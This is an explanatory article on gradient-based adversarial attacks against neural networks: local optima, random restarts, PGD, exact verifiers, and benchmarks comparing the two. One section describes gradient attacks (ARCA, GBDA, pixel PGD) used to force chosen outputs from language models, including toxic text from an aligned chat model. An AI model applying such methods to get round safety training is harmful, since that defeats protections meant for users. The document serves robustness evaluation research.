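# Local minima in gradient-based attacks on neural networks, and whether random restarts help

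## What does a gradient attack search for, and what does it mean for it to get stuck?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a neural network misclassifies it. In image recognition, the change can be too small for a person to see. Researchers look for adversarial examples to measure how badly a network can fail and to test defences, and most of their tools are gradient-based attacks. These attacks compute how the network's output would respond to a small change in each pixel, move the image a little in the direction that pushes the output away from the correct answer, and repeat.

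A gradient attack follows local slopes, so it can get stuck at an adversarial example that is worse than the best one, or at an image that the network still labels correctly even though an adversarial example lies nearby. The usual remedy is to run the attack again from several randomly perturbed copies of the image and keep the best result. Whether this helps depends on why the attack got stuck.

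### Scores, margins and the size of a change

A classifier takes an input and produces one number, called a logit, for each class it can recognise. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. A final function, the softmax, usually turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. If a network gives a photograph of a cat logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and −2.0 for "truck", the margin is 0.5. If the margin falls below zero, the network misclassifies the image.

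A toy image of three pixels is enough to show the rest. Let each pixel have a brightness between 0 and 1, let the image be x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.95), and suppose that near this image the margin follows the formula

m = 1.05 − 0.5·x₁ + 2·x₂ − x₃

which gives a margin of 0.25. Now brighten the first pixel by 0.04, darken the second by 0.10 and brighten the third by 0.05. The new image is (0.54, 0.10, 1.00), its margin is −0.02, and it is an adversarial example.

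The size of that change depends on the norm used to measure it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel, here 0.10. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, here about 0.12. The L0 norm is the number of altered pixels, here three. None of them matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but each can be used to set a definite limit on the change, called the budget and written ε. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which lets every colour value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

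An untargeted attack searches for an input that the network puts in any wrong class, while a targeted attack searches for one that it puts in a chosen wrong class. The untargeted problem is easier in principle. However, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) reports that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes gives better results than one untargeted run. This would not happen if the untargeted search were perfect, because any example that a targeted run finds also counts as a success for the untargeted attack.

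### Two problems and the link between them

One way to pose the search is to look for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: the network misclassifies x + δ, and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

Here δ is the change to the input and ‖δ‖ is its norm. At the solution, ‖δ‖ is the minimum distortion, the distance from the input to its nearest adversarial example.

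The other way fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

The correct class is y, and L is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that the attack optimises in place of whether the input is misclassified. The attack can't follow the slope of misclassification itself because, almost everywhere, a tiny change to a pixel leaves the label unchanged and the slope is zero.

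An adversarial example exists within a budget exactly when the minimum distortion is no larger than that budget, so anyone who can solve the fixed-budget problem can find the minimum distortion by binary search. Carlini and colleagues recommend running this search separately for each input. For the toy image, the example above shows that a budget of 0.10 is enough. At 0.05, the lowest achievable margin is 0.075, so no adversarial example exists. At 0.075, the lowest margin is 0.0125, which is still positive. At 0.0875, it is −0.019, so an adversarial example exists. These four trials place the minimum distortion between 0.075 and 0.0875, and more trials would narrow that range around the true value of 0.08.

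Conversely, if we know the minimum distortion for every input in a test set, we can answer the fixed-budget question at every budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on this, and plots how the share of inputs whose minimum distortion exceeds ε changes as ε increases.

The accuracy of the binary search depends on the attack it runs in each trial. The trials on the toy image were exact because its formula was linear. On a real network, the attack can get stuck and fail even when the budget is large enough for an attack to succeed. The search then moves on to larger budgets and overestimates the distance.

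### How the main attacks move

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one slope per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack of a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The attack moves every pixel by the full budget, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were linear around x, this step would increase it as much as possible under an L-infinity limit. For logistic regression, a classifier with a linear score, the step is the most damaging one available, but for a deep network it is an approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a network with maxout units misclassified 89.4%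 of the altered images. We can't tell from this figure whether the remaining tenth had no adversarial example within the budget or had one that the single step missed.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many shorter steps and recomputes the slopes after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) )

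where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any pixel that has left the allowed set to the nearest permitted value. Despite the word "descent" the untargeted version climbs, since it raises the loss of the correct class. The first point may be the original image or a random point within the budget. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, treat that random start as the only difference between PGD and the older basic iterative method. They call it a "random restart" although PGD applies it once, at the beginning. The two are worth keeping apart: a random start is one perturbed beginning, and restarts are repeated runs from new random starts, of which the attacker keeps the best result for each input.

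Here is one PGD step on the toy image, with a budget of 0.10, a step size of 0.08, and the negative of the margin as the loss.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Random start | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Slope of the loss | +0.5 | −2 | +1 | |
| After a step of 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 1.05 | |
| Allowed range | 0.40–0.60 | 0.10–0.30 | 0.85–1.00 | |
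| After projection | 0.54 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

The step uses only the signs of the slopes, so all three pixels move by 0.08, although the second matters four times as much as the first. Projection then moves the second pixel back to the edge of the budget and the third back to full white. The margin is already negative, so the attack has succeeded. Another step would bring the first pixel to its limit of 0.60 and the margin to −0.05, the lowest value possible within this budget. The adversarial example in the table is at an L-infinity distance of 0.10, although a closer one exists just beyond 0.08. PGD doesn't search for the closer one because its objective doesn't reward smaller changes.

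The Carlini-Wagner attack does contain one. Its L2 version minimises a sum of two terms:

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( highest logit of any class other than t − logit of t, 0 )

In this targeted form, t is the chosen wrong class, and f falls to zero once t has the highest logit. An untargeted attack replaces the difference inside f with the margin. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to causing an error relative to staying close to the original image. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on a digit classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but at greater distances. They therefore run a binary search for the smallest c that works, separate from the search over budgets. The attack also writes each pixel as a rescaled hyperbolic tangent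 of an unrestricted variable, which keeps brightness between 0 and 1 without projection.

### Local optima and their basins

The toy margin is linear, so every start leads to the same corner of the allowed set. Deep networks are not linear, and Mądry and colleagues found many separate local maxima of the loss around ordinary test images. A local optimum is a point that no small allowed move improves, though a better point may exist elsewhere. The term covers both maxima and minima, since some attacks maximise and others minimise. The slope at a local optimum need not be zero. At the corner (0.60, 0.10, 1.00) of the toy problem, the loss still slopes upward in all three pixels, but every improving move leaves the allowed set.

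Now suppose the attack can change only one pixel, by up to 0.10 in either direction. The margin peaks at 0.30 when the pixel is 0.02 brighter than in the original image. It falls linearly on both sides of this peak, to 0.05 at full darkening and −0.04 at full brightening. An attack that starts at the original image is on the darker side of the peak, so each step darkens the pixel further. It stops at full darkening, where the margin is 0.05 and the network still classifies the image correctly. Full brightening gives an adversarial example, and the attack reaches it from any start where the pixel is more than 0.02 brighter than in the original.

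A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given attack ends at the same optimum or in the same adversarial region. This example has two basins, a useful one 0.08 wide and another 0.12 wide, so a uniformly random start lands in the useful one two times in five. Basins depend on both the attack and the network, since a long step can carry a search across a dip that would stop a search with shorter steps.

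An attack can succeed even if it ends at an inferior optimum. If the margin at full darkening were −0.01 instead of 0.05, the attack from the original image would still end at the worse of the two optima, but the network would misclassify the result, and a test with a fixed budget would count it as a full success. A local optimum affects such a test only when it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, the surface where the margin is zero. It can still affect a search for the minimum distortion. In the modified example, the margin reaches zero at a distance of about 0.096 on the dark side and about 0.091 on the bright side, so an attack confined to the dark side overstates the minimum distance by about 6%. Local optima can therefore cause errors in measured distances without changing robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after an attack.

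The usual surrogate loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Its global maximum may not be an adversarial example, even when one exists. Suppose a network with three classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each at one point, and gives the correct class 0.45 and one of the others 0.55 at a second point. The first point has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but the network classifies it correctly and misclassifies the second. The negative margin avoids this problem because its global maximum is positive whenever an adversarial example exists, as Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Gradient steps may still fail to reach that maximum.

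### Three kinds of failure

When an attack returns a correctly classified image, convergence to an inferior optimum is only one possible cause. The attack may also have stopped before it converged, or the gradient may have carried no useful information. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-ran the published evaluations of several defences, on 100 test inputs each, and found cases of all three. (They also found plainer mistakes. Several popular software libraries returned the last point of a PGD run even when the run had passed through an adversarial example earlier.)

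A defence that adds a "reject" class for suspicious inputs provides a clear case of an inferior optimum. Some attack runs entered the region where the network predicts that class and stayed there, although there were inputs elsewhere that the network accepted and misclassified. Pintor and colleagues gave the attack more steps and a loss that steers it away from the reject class, and robust accuracy fell from 75% to 3%. The extra steps account for part of the drop, since the original runs had not converged either.

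The simplest failure to fix is stopping too early. A defence built from several diverse networks had a measured robust accuracy of 48% when its designers tested it with 10 steps of PGD, but 0% when Pintor and colleagues used 100 steps. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. For a budget of 8/255, they expect most attacks with direct access to the network to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. But a loss that has stopped rising does not prove that the search has reached a local optimum. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes. At every step size, the loss levelled off below the value reached by a variant that shrinks its steps. A search with a fixed step size can keep jumping back and forth over a better point without landing on it.

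An uninformative gradient often comes from the loss function. The gradient of cross-entropy is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

where z denotes a logit and p a probability. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and the whole expression shrinks towards zero. A small gradient does little harm to PGD under an L-infinity limit, which uses only the signs, until computer arithmetic rounds the slopes to exactly zero and no sign remains. Croce and Hein observed this in one CIFAR-10 model. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the logits by a constant, an operation that changes none of the model's decisions. Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network on another network's softened outputs, owed its apparent strength to the same effect: Pintor and colleagues had the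 attack work on the logits instead of the softmax outputs, and robust accuracy went from 95% to 1%. Other models have gradients of normal size that point in nearly random directions because the loss fluctuates over tiny distances. The general name for a model whose gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples remain is gradient masking.

One run can show several of these symptoms at once, and the remedies differ. A new starting point directly addresses an inferior optimum, but it can't make up for too few steps. If the gradient is useless, a new starting point helps only if the problem is limited to the area around the original image. This is one reason Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, started their attacks at a random offset.

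### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Anyone can verify a successful attack by feeding the altered image to the network, checking that the label is wrong and measuring the distance from the original image. A failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust, because robustness is a claim about every point within the budget and the attack has visited only a few. The distance that an attack returns is therefore an upper bound on the minimum distortion, and the robust accuracy measured with it is an upper bound on the true value. Failure to find an adversarial example proves robustness only when the search is done by a complete verifier, a program that either finds an example within the budget or proves that none exists. Such programs become too slow as networks grow.

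The bound can be very loose. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's true vulnerability and the vulnerability that a given attack exposes its "obscurity" to that attack. Their search, which estimates slopes from small random perturbations instead of computing gradients, reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classification, from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10. It reduced the accuracy of a denoising defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 75% to zero. Nobody could have told from the original figures alone that they were wrong. Pintor and colleagues examined an adversarially trained network, one trained on adversarial examples generated against it, with a measured robust accuracy of 48%. The same figure was first reported for the ensemble whose accuracy later fell to zero. Their checks found no fault in the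 adversarially trained network's evaluation, so its 48% is more credible, but its true robust accuracy could still be lower.

Combining attacks tightens the bound. For each input, Scionis and colleagues take the smallest distance found by any attack in a large pool, and they describe the result as optimal only relative to that pool. Restarts work the same way, because the attacker keeps the best result for each input. An extra run can therefore lower the measured robust accuracy but cannot raise it. If the figure stops falling after many restarts, it may have reached the true value, or every run may be failing for the same reason.

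## How far from the best adversarial example do gradient attacks end up?

An attack's result is only an upper bound on the minimum distortion, so measuring how far it is from the minimum requires another way to find the true value. A complete verifier can compute it for small networks. For larger ones, researchers compare many attacks with one another or build test cases around adversarial examples they already know exist.

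### How a verifier finds the nearest adversarial example

The method is easiest to follow for a network of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The points where units switch on or off divide the allowed set into pieces, and on each piece every logit is a linear function of the pixels. Finding the lowest margin on one piece is therefore a routine calculation. A verifier works through the pieces and can discard a whole group at once if it proves that none of them contains an adversarial example. It doesn't follow slopes from a starting point, so it can't get stuck at an inferior optimum.

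The one-pixel example from the previous section, where the margin peaks at 0.30 and falls away on both sides, is a network of this kind with two ReLUs. If d is the change in the pixel's brightness, the margin is

m = 0.30 − 2.083 · max(0.02 − d, 0) − 4.25 · max(d − 0.02, 0)

With a budget of 0.10, d can range from −0.10 to 0.10. When only the first unit is on, the pixel is on the dark side of the peak and the lowest margin is 0.05. When only the second unit is on, the lowest margin is −0.04. Both units are off only at the peak, and they can't both be on. The verifier has covered every possibility and returns the adversarial example with a margin of −0.04, whereas a gradient attack from the original image ends at a margin of 0.05.

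To find the nearest adversarial example, the researcher repeats this calculation in a binary search over budgets. At a budget of 0.0875, the lowest margin in the allowed set is 0.013, so the set contains no adversarial example. At 0.09375, the lowest margin is −0.013, and the verifier returns an example. The minimum distortion, about 0.0906, lies between these two budgets, and each further trial halves the interval containing it. If the verifier finds no example, the budget is certain to be too small, whereas a failed attack doesn't prove this. The last example found is therefore the nearest one to within the width of the final interval.

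Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. For a ReLU with output y and an input z that lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, they write

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

If a is 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The network becomes a list of linear inequalities plus one yes-or-no variable for each unit that might switch, and the solver can minimise the distance without a binary search. The solver may also temporarily let some of the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which makes the problem linear and gives a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the solver can skip every combination of settings the bound covers.

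In the worst case, each undecided unit doubles the number of combinations, so 50 of them allow more than 10¹⁵. This growth limits the size of the networks a verifier can handle. However, only the units that can switch within the budget count. In the one-pixel example with a budget of 0.01, the first unit is always on and the second always off, which leaves a single linear piece. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same 4,804 ReLUs at a budget of 0.1. The one trained to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case loss had 121 undecided units for an average image and took 3.5 seconds to verify. The one trained on adversarial examples had 546 and took 136 seconds.

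Training for provable robustness also made it possible to verify a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, of which about 1,900 were undecided for each image. The solver reached its 20-minute time limit on only 0.31% of the images. But the training made the network much less accurate, and it misclassified 73% of the images even without an attack. Exact figures therefore come mostly from networks that are very small or were trained to be easy to verify.

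### The gap in distance

In 2017, researchers used Reluplex, an early complete verifier, to measure how close the Carlini-Wagner attack comes to the nearest adversarial example, and they revised the work in 2018. Their digit classifier had three layers, with 24 units in each hidden layer. They took ten MNIST images, paired each with all nine wrong classes, and ran the attack on the resulting 90 cases. They then gave each adversarial example to Reluplex as the upper end of a binary search. They did the same for an adversarially trained copy of the network. These are the results under the L-infinity norm, for the cases that Reluplex solved:

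| | Cases solved | Mean distance found by the attack | Mean minimum distortion | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | about 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained copy | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | about 11.6% |

The last column averages the gaps in individual cases, so it differs a little from the ratio of the two means. On the plain network, the means differ by about one of a pixel's 255 brightness steps, which nobody would notice in the image. But in some cases the gap was 30–40%. The researchers suggested that the attack had started in the wrong direction and ended up in a worse local minimum.

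Reluplex solved only 38 of the 90 cases on the plain network, and these are not a random sample because they were the easiest to solve. The gap in the other 52 is unknown. A search that runs out of time gives only an upper bound on the minimum distortion, since a closer adversarial example may exist in the region the verifier has not ruled out. A gap calculated from that bound is therefore a lower bound on the true gap.

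The researchers could not explain why the adversarially trained network was so much easier to verify. They had guessed that its ReLUs switched less often, so they counted how many units changed state between each original image and its adversarial example. The counts did not differ significantly between the two networks. Tjeng and colleagues later counted the units that could switch for some input within the perturbation budget, and found that adversarial training alone makes many more units provably fixed. This may explain the difference, since verification has to cover every input within the budget, not just the original image and the adversarial example.

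Reluplex solved 35 of the cases on both networks. In these, adversarial training increased the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. The attack alone gave 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of about 4.3. The two factors are close because the attack overestimated both distances by a similar proportion. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average. This is close to the attack's usual error, so the attack's distances alone would have been weak evidence of the decrease.

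### The gap at a fixed budget

How much a 12% error in distance matters at a fixed budget depends on how many inputs have their nearest adversarial example just within that budget. If an attack overshot every minimum distortion by 12%, it would fail at a budget of 0.10 only for inputs whose nearest adversarial example lies between about 0.089 and 0.10. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect directly by running PGD and their verifier on the same test sets. The clearest comparison uses four digit classifiers with the same architecture (two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units), each trained for provable robustness at a different budget. For every test image, the verifier determined whether an adversarial example existed within the budget.

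| Budget | Error without an attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. It excludes images that the network gets wrong without any attack, which count toward all the error rates but are irrelevant to how well PGD works. At the smallest budget, 0.1, the network misclassified 189 of the 10,000 unaltered test images. Another 249 had an adversarial example within the budget. PGD found one for 222 of them and missed 27, or 11%. Someone who saw only the two error rates for this budget, 4.11% and 4.38%, would probably conclude that PGD was nearly perfect. At a budget of 0.4, 2,285 correctly classified images were vulnerable,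 and PGD missed 976, or 43%.

Each row is a different network, so the larger budget may not explain the whole rise from 11% to 43%. The same trend appears in a larger convolutional classifier with 48,064 ReLUs, also trained separately for each budget. PGD missed about 7% of the vulnerable images at 0.1 and 34% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it missed at least 15% on a small convolutional network with a budget of 2/255, and at least 18% on the residual network with a budget of 8/255.

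Those networks were all trained for provable robustness, which is not how most defences work. There is less evidence for adversarially trained networks. For a network with two fully connected hidden layers of 200 units, the verifier determined whether each image was vulnerable, and PGD had missed 12% of the vulnerable images at a budget of 0.1. For a convolutional network, PGD gave an error of 4.10%, and the verifier could show only that the true error lay between 4.21% and 7.21%, so PGD may have missed anywhere from 3% to half of the vulnerable images.

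Errors this uneven can distort a comparison between defences. At a budget of 0.3, the larger convolutional classifier was 3.0 percentage points ahead of the smaller one when measured with PGD, but only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead when measured with the verifier. Almost half of the apparent advantage came from adversarial examples that PGD failed to find.

The table doesn't show why PGD failed. Tjeng and colleagues don't state how many steps it took in this evaluation, and their appendix analyses it from a single random start. PGD may therefore have missed some examples because it stopped too early, and others because it needed a second start. The misses were concentrated among images whose minimum distortion was close to the budget, where a moderate error in distance can make the attack fail. The figures are best read as the failure rate of one ordinary PGD evaluation of that period, and a more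 thorough attack would probably have missed fewer examples.

### What verifier competitions add

Since 2020, teams that build verifiers have competed each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Its networks are far larger than the early ones. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 edition included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and an ImageNet classifier with 138 million. However, verifiers do not necessarily solve the tasks, and one that runs out of time scores nothing. Some of the tasks on the largest classifier also let only a single pixel change.

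Competition scores don't show how often these verifiers find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. A tool earns 10 points for a valid adversarial example regardless of how it found it. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) points out that many verifiers start with a gradient attack and begin the slower search only if the attack fails, so a tool may earn those points for an example that PGD found. Some of the people who propose tasks also run an attack first and drop the images on which it succeeds.

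One such set of tasks does give a little evidence about restarts. It uses CIFAR-10 images and two small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a budget of 1/255. Its designers ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and removed every image on which the attack succeeded. They also removed the images that a simple verifier could prove safe, and kept 100 of the rest for each network. Zhou and colleagues report that no participant in the 2023 competition found an adversarial example in this set.

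We would expect this if 1,000 restarts had found nearly everything. But each tool had only 100 seconds per image, and the designers had already removed the easy proofs, so some of the remaining images may have adversarial examples that no tool had time to find. One tool, Marabou, reported a proof for every image in the set, but the proofs were unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver. Nobody could catch the mistake with a counterexample, because the set had no known adversarial examples.

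Zhou and colleagues responded by building networks with known adversarial examples that attacks fail to find. For half of the images in each training set, they chose a random point within the budget and a random wrong class. They then trained the network to assign that point to the wrong class. At the same time, they used ordinary adversarial training, a competing objective that removes adversarial examples PGD can reach. Attacks found a planted point more easily when the wrong class beat the correct one by a wide margin there, so Zhou and colleagues capped the margin. Training also had difficulty converging because each new round of adversarial examples undid the effect of earlier rounds, so they had to train on examples from several recent rounds together. Finally, they ran a stronger attack and discarded the planted example for every image on which it succeeded.

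The resulting collection has 26 networks, of several architectures, with 206 hidden adversarial examples. It exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026. It also proves that a network can pass a strong gradient attack while a known adversarial example lies within the budget. It doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues trained the networks to produce this failure and kept only the cases where they succeeded.

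"Provably nearest" refers to an idealised version of the network, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run a network. At the minimum distortion, the margin is zero by definition, so tiny rounding errors can change the label of the nearest adversarial example. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted adversarial examples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove that none existed while another received credit for finding one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule for 2026. The input must respect its limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers don't treat the result as evidence against another tool's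 proof. These small errors matter little for a gap of 12%.

### Comparing an attack with the best of many

When no verifier can finish, researchers can still compare an attack with the best result that any attack has achieved. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the more promising ones on four ImageNet classifiers. Each attack had a combined limit of 2,000 network evaluations and gradient computations per image. The reference for each image was the smallest distance that any attack found.

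They score each attack by its "optimality", which they define through the areas under curves of robust accuracy. The definition is equivalent to

optimality = (ε₀ − mean distance found by the attack) / (ε₀ − mean reference distance)

Here ε₀ is the largest reference distance in the test set. Both means cover the images that the network classifies correctly, and any distance above ε₀ counts as ε₀. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial example within ε₀ for any image scores zero. Suppose ε₀ is 0.10, the mean reference distance is 0.04 and an attack's mean distance is 0.05. The attack's mean distance is 25% larger than the reference mean, and its score is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.10 − 0.04), or 83%.

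Under the L-infinity norm, the best attack on CIFAR-10 was a targeted version of Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's variant of PGD that adapts its step size. The targeted version tries several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. Cinà and colleagues scored it at 97.6%, the untargeted version at 97.5%, and the single-step fast gradient sign method at 62.9%. On ImageNet, the best L-infinity score was 99.2%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so each ended farther from the original image than necessary in at least some cases.

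With the numbers in the example above, a score of 97.6% would mean that the distances were 3.6% too long on average, not 2.4%. If ε₀ were five times the mean reference distance, they would be 9.6% too long, which is close to the gap in the Reluplex experiment. The reference is only the best known result, so every score is too high if all the attacks miss the same nearer example.

Much of the variation between scores came from implementation choices and the query limit, not the shape of the loss. On ImageNet under the L-infinity norm, Auto-PGD scored 39.1% in its original code and 97.0% in another library. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy, while the library used a margin-based loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack was among the five worst on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm, with 62.5%, although it had come within about 12% of the optimum on the small digit classifier.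 Its usual settings allow thousands of steps for each of several values of the constant c, but here the steps and the search for c were limited to 2,000 queries in total.

Restarts caused one of the largest drops in score. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code but only about 26% in a library that gave it five random starts instead of one. Auto-PGD works with a fixed perturbation budget, so the benchmark has to run it at several budgets to find the smallest that works. The extra starts used up the queries before the search reached the smaller budgets. When the number of queries is fixed, each restart leaves fewer for everything else, and here they would have been much more useful in the search over budgets.

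### Tests with known solutions in text

In text, researchers can sometimes show that a solution exists by trying a very large number of short inputs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used this method to test attacks on language models. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. An attack searches for input tokens that make the model produce a chosen output.

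They built the tests on GPT-2, a small language model, because the brute-force search would have taken too much compute on a larger one. They took passages from Wikipedia and tried many token sequences in front of each, up to a million when they couldn't try them all. For some passages, the model almost always continued the same way but continued differently after a few rare sequences. They made the rarest continuation the target. The targets were harmless, and the brute-force search had already shown that each was reachable. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the target, even if it wasn't the known one.

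Two published gradient-based attacks, ARCA and GBDA, failed most of these tests. With as many tokens as the known solution, ARCA passed 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many, they passed 30.6% and 9.5%. Both attacks missed far more often than PGD did in the comparison with exact verification, but the two tests differ in difficulty. Carlini and colleagues picked targets that appeared about once in a million tries, whereas Tjeng and colleagues used every image in the test set.

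Text is also harder to search than images. A small step along the slope changes pixels slightly and leads to another valid image, but no valid token is a small step away from another, so an attack can use the gradient only as a guide to which replacement might work. A failed run may have reached a local optimum, where no single replacement improves the result, or the gradient may have pointed to the wrong replacements. When Carlini and colleagues attacked models that accept images as well as text, PGD on the pixels produced the chosen output in every trial within 500 steps. They set practically no limit on the size of the change, which made the task easier, but PGD needed only small changes.

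The known-solution tests changed how they read their other results. The same two attacks had made Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid harmful output, produce toxic text in at most 8% of attempts. That could have meant that Vicuna was robust. But the attacks also missed most of the solutions known to exist on a much easier model, so they may have missed inputs that would have worked on Vicuna too.

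## What in the geometry of the problem creates inferior local optima?

Inferior local optima have two sources. The margin of a network rises and falls across the input space, so a search can reach the bottom of a dip that isn't the lowest one. The perturbation budget and the pixel limits also stop a search at edges where the margin is still falling. The way a designer writes the loss or the limits can also make an attack halt at a point that isn't an optimum at all.

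### Linear pieces and the kinks between them

A verifier works through the pieces on which a ReLU network's logits are linear. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, call each piece a linear region, and the list of units that are on or off within it the activation pattern. Inside one region, the gradient of an output f is a product of matrices:

∇f = w · D_L W_L ⋯ D₁ W₁

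Here W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices of the hidden layers and w holds the output weights. Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The product is the same for every input in the region, so the slopes are constant up to the border. At the border a unit switches, which changes one entry of a D and can change every pixel's slope.

In a network with one hidden layer, a unit that raises the margin when it is on bends the margin's surface upward at the border where it switches on, while a unit that lowers the margin bends it downward. If all the bends were upward, the margin would be convex and have no inferior local minima. If all were downward, it would be concave. Networks generally contain both kinds of unit, so the margin is neither. The surface also bends downward where two wrong classes are tied for the highest logit.

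Two units that switch within the budget are enough to trap an attack. Let d be the change in one pixel's brightness, let the budget be 0.10, and let the margin be

m = 0.25 − 5·d + 8·max(d − 0.04, 0) − 8·max(d − 0.06, 0)

The margin falls as the pixel brightens from its original value, reaching 0.05 at d = 0.04. The first unit switches on at that point, and the margin rises to 0.11 at d = 0.06. The second unit then switches on, and the margin falls again, to −0.09 at the edge of the budget. An attack with short steps settles around d = 0.04 and does not reach the adversarial examples beyond d = 0.082. An attack with a step of 0.035 moves to d = 0.035, 0.07 and 0.10, and succeeds because its second step happens to land past the peak at d = 0.06.

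At the bottom of this dip, the slope is −5 on one side and 3 on the other. On a smooth surface, the gradient shrinks towards zero near a local optimum, so a small gradient is a useful sign that the search is close to one. Tong and colleagues point out that ReLU networks lack this sign, because their optima lie on the borders and the gradient may be large right beside them. Their search method therefore counts the steps that bring little improvement and, after a set number, restarts from a perturbed copy of the best point found. They tested it on networks with random, untrained weights, not on adversarial examples.

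An attack can find the exact optimum of each region it searches and still get stuck in an inferior local optimum. One of the older methods that Tong and colleagues compare with theirs finds the exact optimum of the current region, steps just over the border, and does the same in the next region. In the one-pixel example, it would go straight to 0.04, find nothing lower in the next region, and stop.

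### What the hardness proof covers

Such pieces can fit together in ways that make a network hard to search. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the verifier of that name, showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear limits on the network's inputs and outputs. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that solves such a problem quickly in every case. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them.

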